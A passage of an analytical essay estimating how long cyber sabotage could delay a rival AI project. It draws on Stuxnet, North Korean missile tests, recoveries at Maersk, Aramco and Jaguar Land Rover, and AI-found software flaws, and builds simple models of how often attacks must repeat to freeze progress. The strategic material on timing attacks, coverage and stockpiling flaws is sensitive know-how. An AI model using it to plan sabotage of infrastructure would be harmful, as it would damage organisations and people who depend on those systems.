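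A project that had lost most of its chips could therefore use public methods to rebuild last year's model with fairly little compute, but it would struggle to match this year's best. The data end in early 2025, and the balance may have shifted since then as companies put more effort into training models to reason.

Some ideas also become more valuable as compute increases. In the usual estimates, a new method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the saving vary. If the old method needs an amount of compute *C* to reach a certain result, the new one needs:

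compute with the new method = *C* / *f*(*C*)

The experiment compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In Epoch AI's account, *f* was 6.3 at the smaller of two scales and 26 at the larger, which used 30 times as much compute. At that rate, cutting a project's compute by 90% would shrink the Transformer's advantage by a factor of about 2.6. An attack on compute can therefore also reduce the value of the ideas a project still has.

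Gundlach and colleagues calculated that 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to the Transformer and better balancing model size and data. Both changes saved more compute at larger scales. The other changes they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total but appeared to work about equally well at any scale, so a damaged project could still benefit fully from them. The 88% is much less certain than the measurements themselves, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters and they had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of modern training.

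Even a published method needs testing on a project's own data and machines. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI can draw on many public ideas, yet they still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

### What the leading companies keep secret

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their own models on it. Leading companies now reveal much less about how they train their best models. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers consistently got more from their compute than others, which suggests that part of their know-how does not spread quickly. But even after the researchers adjusted for each company's average, efficiency varied 41-fold between the major developers' more and less efficient models. Some of the apparent know-how may therefore come from tuning individual models to do well on the study's test.

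Even basic measurements of progress are usually private. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic published its own record in response, and its chief science officer noted that "labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

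OpenAI's figures suggest that the leaders may know much that outsiders don't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this phase of training for two years, and then applied two years' worth of research at once. On either account, outsiders saw the figures months after the improvement began, and cannot learn from them how to reproduce it.

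If gw is right, the episode also suggests that a sabotaged project's researchers could collect ideas while most of its machines were down and apply them together when the machines returned. They would need some compute to find out which ideas worked, but small experiments are the easiest work to move to rented chips.

Secrecy matters most to a sabotaged leader, which has nobody ahead to copy. Suppose a leader is six months ahead because of methods it has never published, and an attack destroys all its models, code and records. It could use public methods and open-weight models to get back to roughly the level of its followers, but it would have to rebuild the six-month lead from its staff's knowledge. An attack on know-how might therefore erase a leader's whole lead, but is unlikely to leave it far behind everyone else for long if its compute is intact.

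### Sending weights and insights away before an attack

A project that expects an attack can protect its knowledge by copying it somewhere else first. The research organisation Forethought raises this possibility in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. The two countries would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while their computing power continued to grow. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the other broke the deal.

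Forethought objects that detecting a violation could take days. In that time, a country that broke the deal could develop better AI, then send the weights and algorithmic insights elsewhere just before its data centres were destroyed. It would then have a "decisive headstart" in the race to rebuild. Its safest approach would be to copy everything continually rather than wait for a warning. Sending even a trillion-parameter model's weights could take less than half an hour.

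The same precaution would help against cyber sabotage, but only if the project took it early, since hackers give no warning. Regular copies could also contain corruption that nobody has noticed, and every extra storage site gives thieves another target. A project could limit the risk of theft by encrypting the copies and keeping the keys elsewhere.

The victim of a one-sided cyberattack is less likely to have this head start. In Forethought's scenario, both countries lose their data centres, so the one with better weights and methods rebuilds from a stronger position. In a one-sided attack, the attacker's machines keep running. The victim's saved weights would shorten its delay, but the attacker would still be advancing while the victim rebuilt. The victim would begin rebuilding with a lead only if it had been ahead before the attack and retaliation had also stopped the attacker's machines.

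## How long did past cyber sabotage hold its targets back?

The best-documented victims of cyber sabotage lost weeks or months, and all of them resumed their work. Iran's uranium plant at Natanz probably lost less than half a year's output to the Stuxnet worm, and it kept producing throughout. Companies whose computer networks went down have usually restored their main services within two to six weeks, though full recovery took longer. The evidence from North Korea's missile programme is much weaker, because nobody outside the US government can say which failures, if any, were sabotage.

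### What Stuxnet broke at Natanz

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Most experts think the United States and Israel built it. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) reports that it attacked about once a month, so the sabotage was a long campaign of small attacks rather than one large one.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected the plant. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges, arranged in linked groups of 164 called cascades. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the total, in late 2009 or early 2010. Six cascades in that section were still out of use in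 August 2010, at least six months after the damage.

The centrifuges were an old and fragile design, and up to 10% of them broke each year in normal use, or about 870 machines at a plant of that size. Stuxnet therefore destroyed slightly more than would normally break in a bad year, and Iran had designed Natanz so that staff could replace broken centrifuges quickly. The number destroyed also fits the attackers' apparent wish to stay hidden, since a sudden collapse of the whole plant would have made Iranian engineers suspect sabotage.

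Some of the lost time came from Iran's response. Van Dine reports that engineers shut down cascades for months, which protected the centrifuges but also kept them from enriching uranium. An AI project makes a similar choice when it keeps computers off until staff have checked them.

The plant stopped enriching completely only once in this period. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, describe a halt of less than a week, which began on 16 November 2010 and had ended by 22 November. Iran gave no reason, but it may have been removing Stuxnet from its computers.

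### Iran's output kept rising

By November 2008 Natanz had produced 839 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). By February 2013 Iran's total had reached 8,271 kg. These figures count everything Iran had produced since 2007, although the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes them as Iran's stockpile. Iran had already processed some of the material further, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) implies that 5,974 kg remained in its original form that February, about seven times the 2008 total.

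The next table shows why people disagree about Stuxnet. The output figures come from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Update on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) and count only the uranium in the compound, which is about two thirds of the compound's weight. The centrifuge count for early 2011 comes from Jones's *What Cyber Attack?* (2011). The first two figures for uranium feed are estimates by Albright's institute, as reported in the Iran Times, and the last is derived from IAEA data.

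| Measure | Up to the end of 2009 | 2010 to early 2011 | Winter 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed at Natanz | 8,692 | About 8,000 | 12,669 |
| Average output per month | 56 kg | 83 kg | 158 kg |
| Uranium feed needed for 1 kg of product | 10 kg | 13 kg | 11 kg |

The plant's output rose by almost half in the year after the worst damage, but the plant stopped expanding and became less efficient that year. It later recovered from both problems.

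Output at Natanz rose, but it might have risen faster without Stuxnet, because the plant was still new and Iran had been adding machines quickly before the attack.

### Albright, Lindsay and Barzashka on the delay

Albright and his colleagues concluded that Stuxnet caused a real but limited delay. In a later analysis, quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they said it had set back the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. They mainly compared the plant with Iran's plans for it, and by that measure the setback was substantial. In February 2011, Natanz still had fewer centrifuges than at its peak 15 months earlier.

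The Cato Institute quotes political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgement that at best Stuxnet "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay adds that the need for secrecy limited what the attackers could attempt. They made the enrichment plant less efficient instead of trying to wreck it, apparently because they feared Iran would notice.

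Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. She compared each year's production with the previous year's and found no setback, although she accepted that growth might otherwise have been faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she thought the attack had made Iran guard its nuclear sites more carefully. She also thought it had led other countries to believe that the programme was in serious trouble, which let Iran continue with less attention.

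These three accounts differ mainly in what they measure. The plant's expansion stalled for more than a year and its efficiency fell for a while, but its annual output never dropped. Barzashka's claim of a net benefit is the hardest to test because it depends on what Iran and its opponents would have done without Stuxnet.

They also differ in how much damage they attribute to the worm. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the broken centrifuges but admit questions remain. The damaged section was already in difficulty. The number of cascades enriching uranium there fell from 12 in June 2009 to 6 in November. Poorly made parts could have caused some of this. Barzashka considers the evidence for the worm's effect circumstantial and inconclusive.

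### Turning the damage into months

We can use the plant's figures to estimate how much uranium Stuxnet might have cost Iran. Suppose the worm caused the whole loss of efficiency in 2010. Iran produced 83 kg a month while using 13 kg of feed for each kilogram of product. With the old ratio of 10 to 1, the same feed would have yielded:

83 × 13 / 10 ≈ 108 kg a month

The plant would then have lost 25 kg a month, or about 300 kg over the year.

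Broken centrifuges might also have reduced output. Jones reports that in February 2011 Natanz was producing about 90 kg a month from 5,184 working centrifuges, or about 17 kg per 1,000 machines. If 1,000 broken machines would otherwise have run all year, Iran lost another 210 kg, for a total of roughly 510 kg.

| Assumed loss | Delay at the early 2011 rate (90 kg a month) | Delay at the early 2013 rate (158 kg a month) |
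|---|---|---|
| Lower efficiency only: 300 kg | 3.3 months | 1.9 months |
| Lower efficiency and 1,000 idle machines: 510 kg | 5.7 months | 3.2 months |

The second row is probably too high. In February 2011, about 2,800 of the centrifuges installed at Natanz were not enriching uranium, so a shortage of machines was not limiting its output. Both rows also include problems that Stuxnet may not have caused. But the estimate leaves out any machines that Iran would have added if its engineers had not been busy with breakages.

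The delay is shorter in the second column because the plant had grown. Iran needed less than six months to make up 510 kg in early 2011, but only about three months two years later. Growth reduces the effect of lost compute in the same way.

The later assessments of Stuxnet that the Cato Institute cites agree with a delay of a few months, while the first estimates were three to five years. At the 2010 production rate, a three-year delay would mean Iran lost about 3,000 kg of uranium, more than the 2,448 kg it had made in total by February 2011. Those who gave the early estimates may have been thinking about the time needed to build a bomb, which also depends on other work, but the production data don't support a delay of years.

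Albright's institute gave one reason to expect a longer effect. It thought Iran might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, the Iran Times reported, so every broken machine would bring the programme closer to its limit. The limit turned out to be higher or easier to get around than the institute thought. By May 2013 Iran had installed more than 16,000 of these centrifuges, not counting those that had broken, with 13,555 at Natanz and 2,710 at its Fordow plant, according to the IAEA.

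Van Dine cites Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems who analysed the worm, as saying that the attackers could have crippled the plant but chose to weaken it repeatedly instead. If he is right, Natanz is better evidence of how much harm hackers can do while staying hidden for a year or more than of the most harm they can do.

### North Korea's missile tests

In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to make test launches fail in their first seconds. Task & Purpose, a military news site, dates the order to 2013, after a North Korean nuclear test. The Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, said that 88% of launches of the North's most threatening missiles had failed since the programme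 sped up three years earlier.

The best evidence for sabotage was the record of the Musudan, a missile meant to reach American bases on Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016 and succeeded once. According to The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Hacking North Korea's Missiles?*, the Soviet missile it was based on had failed only 13% of the time.

A missile that reliable would have less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing at least seven of eight tests. But the comparison is unfair, because North Korea was flying a modified copy for the first time. If each early test had a 70% chance of failing for ordinary reasons, the chance of a record at least as bad as the Musudan's would be about one in four. An uncorrected design fault would make repeated failures even more likely. The Musudan was also the programme's worst performer, and successes far outnumbered failures among the 66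 missiles North Korea had launched since 2014.

In Axios's *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile*, Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korean weapons, said he was "deeply skeptical" that the United States was responsible and thought normal development problems better explained the failures. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that follows Korean security, called it "a stretch" to say that cyberattacks had raised the failure rate. Other experts Axios consulted found sabotage more plausible, but none could confirm it. The New York Times reported that even the officials running the American programme could rarely tell whether they had caused a particular failure, because bad welding or a faulty part could produce the same result.

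North Korea's later tests put a rough limit on any delay. The first Musudan test failed in April 2016. In May 2017 North Korea successfully flew the Hwasong-12, a new missile with a longer range and a different engine. It tested its first intercontinental missile that July, and in November it tested a larger one that could probably reach all of the United States.

If the Musudan would have worked at the first attempt without American interference, the sabotage set North Korea back by at most about 13 months in getting a missile of that range. The true delay was probably much shorter, because the Musudan flew successfully in June 2016 and some of its failures were surely accidental. Sabotage could also have slowed earlier work that outsiders never saw, but there is no public evidence of how long any such delay lasted.

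North Korea recovered partly by switching from the Musudan to a different missile design, the Hwasong-12. If the attackers had tailored their sabotage to the Musudan, they would have had to start again. But North Korea may have abandoned the Musudan only because it was a bad missile, in which case the failures may even have saved time by pushing engineers towards a better one.

### How long attacked companies took to recover

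Attacks on large companies are a better guide to how long it takes to restore computers. In August 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The Cato Institute describes the attack as one of Iran's responses to Stuxnet. In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its network to NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine and was attributed to Russia by Western governments. At the start of September 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems to contain an intrusion.

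The times in the table are approximate and count from the start of each outage.

| Company | What was hit | Days to partial service | Days to full recovery | Effect on main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 30,000 office computers | 11 | 150 | Oil production continued |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers | 10 | 60 | Shipping volumes fell by about a fifth |
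| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Systems for production, parts and sales | 37 | 75 | Car production stopped for five weeks |

Partial service means something different in each row. Aramco announced after 11 days that it had restored its main internal network, but a consultant who worked on the recovery later said that restoring a secure system took about five months. Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled its computers and servers in ten days, though some staff spent nearly two months rebuilding the rest of its software. Jaguar Land Rover began restarting its factories on 8 October and returned to normal production in mid-November.

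Repair time was a poor measure of how much work each company lost. Aramco's oil wells ran on separate computer systems, so it lost almost no production during a five-month recovery. Maersk's staff took bookings and moved containers by hand, and its business fell by a fifth for ten days, equivalent to losing two full days. Jaguar Land Rover could not build cars by hand, so it lost all production for 37 days. If production then rose steadily to its normal level over the next 37 days, the company lost another 18 or 19 days' worth, bringing the total to about eight weeks.

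Maersk was also lucky. The malware destroyed all but one copy of the directory that controlled who could use which parts of the network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Without it, Maersk would have had to reconstruct the directory. The company had backups of much of its other data but had not planned for losing every copy of the directory at once.

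### Would an AI project recover faster or slower?

Centrifuges and missiles are slow to make, so destroying one delays the victim longer than deleting a file that can be restored from a copy. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges while sanctions limited what it could buy, and even then the delay was probably only a few months. An AI project whose chips are intact and whose code and checkpoints are safely backed up should usually recover sooner, unless the attack broke power transformers or other scarce equipment.

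Maersk's recovery suggests that a large cluster could be cleaned quickly. The company reinstalled about 4,900 machines a day. At that pace, a project could reinstall the 12,500 machines of a 100,000-chip cluster in under three days, compared with 12.5 days at the 1,000 a day assumed earlier. The machines in a cluster are also more alike than a shipping company's, which makes the work easier to automate. But the malware that hit Maersk destroyed data openly, and a project that feared a hidden intruder would need extra time for checks.

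In other ways, an AI project is more exposed than these victims were. Natanz had thousands of idle centrifuges and could lose some without producing less, whereas AI companies try to keep all their chips busy. Aramco and Maersk could do much of their business without their office computers, but a training run can't be done by hand. In that respect, it most resembles Jaguar Land Rover's factories, which produced nothing until enough of the company's systems worked together again.

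AI data centres are also more concentrated than most company networks. Natanz was concentrated in one place too, but its many cascades could run separately, so serious damage in one section left most of the others working. An ordinary training run, by contrast, can stop when a single chip fails.

The malware disabled most of Maersk's computers within hours, even though its offices were all over the world, because the computers ran similar software and accepted instructions from the same central systems. An AI company with ten data centres under one set of administrator accounts could have the same problem.

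These cases may also give a misleading picture of how long sabotage usually delays its targets. Companies must explain a long outage to customers and investors, so the public hears about attacks that cause one. Undiscovered sabotage may have delayed other projects for years, and even when malware such as fast16 is found, its effect on the victim can remain unknown. But attacks that failed or did little damage rarely become famous, which makes the typical attack look more effective than it is.

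The company recoveries suggest that a project with good backups and undamaged equipment would lose between ten days and two months to a single attack that stopped all its machines. The lower figure assumes that staff can reinstall their systems as quickly as Maersk did and soon return to full speed. The upper figure is close to Jaguar Land Rover's eight weeks of lost production. None of the three companies suffered a second attack of the same scale while recovering from the first.

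## How often would attacks have to be repeated to stop progress?

To freeze a rival's progress, an attacker has to succeed again each time the rival is about to recover. If a project recovers in ten days, that takes about 37 successful attacks a year, each stopping nearly all the project's computers. AI tools found thousands of new software flaws in 2026, so an attacker with the best tools might have many ways in. But a lead in using such tools probably lasts only about half a year, and the rival can use similar ones to repair its software.

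### A model of repeated attacks

The recovery time (*D*), the repeat interval (*T*) and the coverage of each attack (*c*) determine how much progress a project makes under repeated attack.

In every interval of *T* days, the affected computers lose *D* days of work. If progress is proportional to the compute in use, then while *D* is less than *T*:

progress left = 1 − *cD*/*T*

Once *D* reaches *T*, the affected computers never get back to useful work, so attacking them more often gains nothing. The others carry on, and:

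progress left = 1 − *c*

Progress stops completely only if each attack affects all the compute and the next one succeeds by the time the compute has recovered. The same formula, applied to accidental failures instead of attacks, gives the 44% calculated earlier for Meta's cluster.

The table shows the result for a project that recovers in ten days.

| Repeat interval | Successes per year | Progress left at full coverage | Progress left at 60% coverage |
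|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 94% | 97% |
| 30 days | 12 | 67% | 80% |
| 10 days | 37 | None | 40% |
| 5 days | 73 | None | 40% |

The company recoveries suggested a range of ten days to two months. If each recovery took two months, six successful attacks a year would be enough to stop progress. If each took six months, two would be enough. Recoveries that long would probably require physical damage. Gladstone AI thinks a cheap attack could do enough damage to cause an outage of six months to a year, but the attacker would have to do this at all the project's sites.

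The table also assumes that each attack lands just as the project recovers from the last one. If the attacker misjudges the recovery and strikes five days late each time, the attacks come every 15 days and the project keeps a third of its normal pace. To time attacks well, the attacker has to know how much damage the last one did. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists accurate damage assessment among the things a decisive cyber campaign would need.

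Suppose the attacker cannot control the timing at all, and successes come at random moments, on average once every ten days. Some will hit a project that is still recovering, while others will follow a long gap. If every attack forces the staff to start their ten-day recovery again, the project works whenever ten days have passed without an attack. The share of time for which this is true is:

e^(−*D*/*T*) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

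To push that share down to 5%, the attacker would need three times as many successes, or about 110 a year.

### Attacks that miss some of the machines

Abecassis's main doubt about cyber sabotage, in his essay for MIRI, is whether it can reach enough of its targets. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. If an attack on an AI project had the same coverage, the project would keep at least 89% of its progress, however often the attacker repeated the attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because Stuxnet's designers seem to have limited the damage to stay hidden. An attacker who wants to freeze progress cannot stay hidden anyway, and could aim to do much more damage.

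An attacker can also make up for low coverage by hitting different parts of a project in turn. Suppose a project has ten separately administered sites, each of which needs its own attack and recovers in ten days. Keeping all ten down takes 365 successful attacks a year, or one a day. This works only if the attacker has a way into every site. If 40% of the machines run software the attacker cannot break into, those machines keep working.

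The project may get more than 40% of its normal progress from those machines by moving its most important work to them, or less if its largest training run needs more chips than it has left. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without big data centres, because algorithms, chips and methods of distributed training keep improving. This suggests that the surviving machines will become more useful over time. The paper argues that deterrence might slow AI progress but could not plausibly halt it permanently.

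The two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, each ended with both sides slowed but neither halted. In the model's terms, neither side combined full coverage with fast enough repetition. But we cannot use the games to estimate the real values of *D*, *T* and *c*, because someone has to decide how much damage each imaginary attack does.

### When the defender learns

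Recovery should get faster with practice. After the first attack, a project has clean copies of its software, a list of things to check and staff who have done the job before. Attacks also get harder as the project closes off the routes that worked.

Suppose every attack has complete coverage, the first recovery takes 30 days, and the second attack comes just as that recovery ends. After each attack, the staff cut the recovery time by a fifth, and the attacker needs a fifth longer to find the next way in.

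| Attack | Recovery time | Time until the next attack | Progress left in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| 2 | 24 days | 36 days | 33% |
| 3 | 19 days | 43 days | 56% |
| 4 | 15 days | 52 days | 70% |
| 5 | 12 days | 62 days | 80% |
| 6 | 10 days | 75 days | 87% |

The freeze lasts only 54 days, until the project recovers from the second attack. The six attacks span about ten months and delay the project by 111 days in total. If each recovery kept taking a fifth less time than the one before, even an endless series of attacks would delay the project by at most 150 days (30 divided by 0.2), or about five months.

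In practice, recovery times would level off, because staff always need some time to find an intruder and check their machines. If they levelled off at five days and attacks came every 75 days, the project would run about 7% slower for as long as the attacks continued.

Attackers also learn from experience. If each new attack had taken this attacker a fifth less time than the last, the time between attacks would have shrunk as fast as the recovery time, and the project would have stayed frozen.

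### Does each attack use up a flaw?

Hackers often get in through a software flaw that lets them do something the owner did not intend. Once an attack reveals the flaw, the software's makers can publish a patch, an update that removes it. The same attack then fails against anyone who has installed the patch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore asks whether repeated sabotage is viable. Both sides might run out of usable methods as they strengthen their defences and use up the methods they have.

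Bahrami and colleagues mention other reasons why cyber weapons have been hard to reuse. A weapon may stop working when the target changes its systems, and an opponent can copy it. They cite a 2017 report in which the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed".

Russia's war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a test of repeated cyberattacks. According to Bahrami and colleagues, Russia opened its 2022 invasion with a series of cyberattacks meant to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy supply. These attacks were limited in scale, Ukraine recovered quickly, and most later attacks achieved little. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that hacking has affected the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger than its target. A state with a large lead in AI might be that much stronger, but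 two leading AI powers would be more evenly matched.

Not every attack uses up a flaw. If the victim never learns how the intruder got in, the same route may work again, so silent corruption may be easier to repeat than a shutdown. An intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. But a project that has lost weeks of work to sabotage has a strong reason to find the route and close it, even if that means replacing every password.

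### Thousands of new flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to repair their software. The results suggest that the supply of undiscovered flaws is very large. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners in this programme found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the model found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

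Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, and 75 had patches. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were still to come.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked the public records almost five months into the programme. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings by then. Its detailed list showed 202 as fixed and its dashboard showed 421, so less than 2% were fixed on either count. Only about a tenth had reached the people who would have to fix them.

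Schneier (2026) was also sceptical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and thought there was "something fishy" about the data.

A freeze that takes 37 successful attacks a year would be harder than it might seem with thousands of unpatched flaws to choose from, because most of them would be useless against any particular AI project. A flaw is useful only if the project's machines run the affected software and the attacker can reach it. Even then, an intruder often needs several flaws to get from the edge of a network to the machines that matter.

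Suppose 10,000 serious flaws remain unpatched, 1% of them are usable against the rival, and each attack uses up four. The attacker then has enough flaws for 25 attacks. If the project takes ten days to recover from each one, those attacks could freeze it for 250 days. If only 0.1% of the flaws were usable, the attacker would have enough for two attacks. These percentages are guesses, and nobody outside the project and its attackers could check them.

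It is also uncertain how well AI can attack a carefully guarded network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Quinn, however, AISI could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Mythos later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, though it completed one in only three of ten attempts.

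### The PHP repairs of October 2026

The emergency repairs to PHP, which about 70% of the world's websites use, show how long a serious flaw can remain usable by attackers. AI companies do not train models with PHP, but they depend on other shared software that might be just as hard to repair.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit points to one of two serious flaws, but the developers do not fix it |
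| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports both flaws |
| 17 October | The first known attempts to exploit them |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches |
| 23 October | Another serious flaw becomes public |
| 19 November | PHP is still preparing the patch for that flaw |

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP's developers could not agree on a fix in 2024 and knew of no way to take over a server through the flaw. Two years later, Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Since several well-equipped teams could find these flaws, a secret attacker could not have counted on being the only one to do so.

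The repair took 71 days even though it was the PHP Foundation's top security priority. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). An attacker who worked out how to use the flaw in 2024 might have had two years to exploit it, while one who discovered it when Calif did would have had about ten weeks.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the patches and that mass activity began shortly after their release. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that 24 firewalls were compromised in attacks on targets in four countries. Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that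 defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

Defenders caused some of the disruption themselves. On 21 October, the owners of hundreds of websites took them offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this was a precaution and did not mean the sites had been hacked. An AI project might also stop its machines after learning of a serious flaw, so it could lose some working time to a disclosure even without an attack.

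PHP still had serious flaws after the two patches, even though it is closely studied. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that the next one became public two days later. Four weeks after that, PHP was about to release a fix but had not yet done so.

Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, partly because many run versions that PHP no longer supports. An AI company should be much better at patching its own cluster, which has newer software and full-time engineers, but it would still have to wait for its suppliers to patch software it didn't make.

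### How long does a lead in finding flaws last?

An attacker must find flaws and turn them into working attacks. There is much better evidence of a lead in the second skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

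A developer on the trend line would therefore have taken about seven months to match Mythos, and OpenAI about four. Anthropic expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon. The UK institute put the lag of open-weight models in hacking ability at four to seven months, so a defender who can only download a model would wait about as long. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long a lead of this size lasts, although the interval allows for more than a year.

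The lead in finding flaws may be much shorter. Recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Extra spending might explain much of that rise, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million worth of free use. Epoch AI also notes that Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with other AI tools. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If older models can find most of the same flaws, a defender could catch up within weeks by spending more on the search.

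These estimates can tell us how long a stock of secret attacks might last. Some of them will stop working before the attacker uses them, because other people find and repair the same flaws. Suppose half the unused attacks are lost in this way every 180 days. If *S* is the number of attacks in stock, *D* is the recovery time and *H* is those 180 days, then at full coverage:

length of freeze = (*H* / 0.69) × ln(1 + 0.69 × *S* × *D* / *H*)

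| Attacks in stock | Recovery time | Freeze if no attack expires | Freeze if half expire every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 days | 250 days | 175 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 1,000 days | 410 days |
| 25 | 60 days | 1,500 days | 500 days |
| 100 | 60 days | 6,000 days | 830 days |

If each recovery takes ten days, an attacker with four times as many attacks can maintain the freeze for only about 2.3 times as long, because more of the attacks expire before they are used. To maintain it indefinitely, the attacker has to find a new attack every ten days, plus replacements for those that expire.

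A leader may be able to keep repeating its attacks. If both sides improve at the same pace, the attacker stays seven months ahead and can keep finding flaws that its rival's tools miss. A freeze might widen the gap, because the rival could not develop better models of its own. But the rival could still improve its defences by downloading other people's models and installing patches from software makers with better tools.

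An attacker that keeps a flaw in common software secret may leave its own systems exposed to a third party that finds the same flaw. If it reports the flaw, everyone gets the patch, including the rival. Programmes such as Project Glasswing therefore reduce the number of attacks available to every state, including the one whose company runs the programme.

### AI-run attacks against AI-run repair

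Bahrami and colleagues argue that past cyberattacks had brief effects mainly because people had to run them. Staff could study only so many targets and run so many campaigns at once, and they needed time to build a new tool after using one. AI could remove these limits. They argue that if attacks came faster than a victim could make or pay for repairs, even reversible effects would become permanent in practice.

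One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attack succeeds every *T* days and each recovery takes *D* days, the ratio of the two speeds is *D*/*T*, and at full coverage a freeze begins when this ratio reaches 1. The proposal is therefore consistent with the model. But its evidence consists of past hacking campaigns and tests of AI's hacking skill, and we can infer little from these about how fast a victim with similar AI could recover.

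Suppose a project needs 20 days to recover from each successful attack, and an attacker needs 60 days to prepare each one. The project keeps 67% of its pace. If AI makes the attacker ten times faster and the defenders five times faster, the recovery time falls to 4 days and the time between attacks to 6, so the project keeps only 33%. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the project again keeps 67%.

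AI has already made some repairs much faster. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy access to. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source repairs largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

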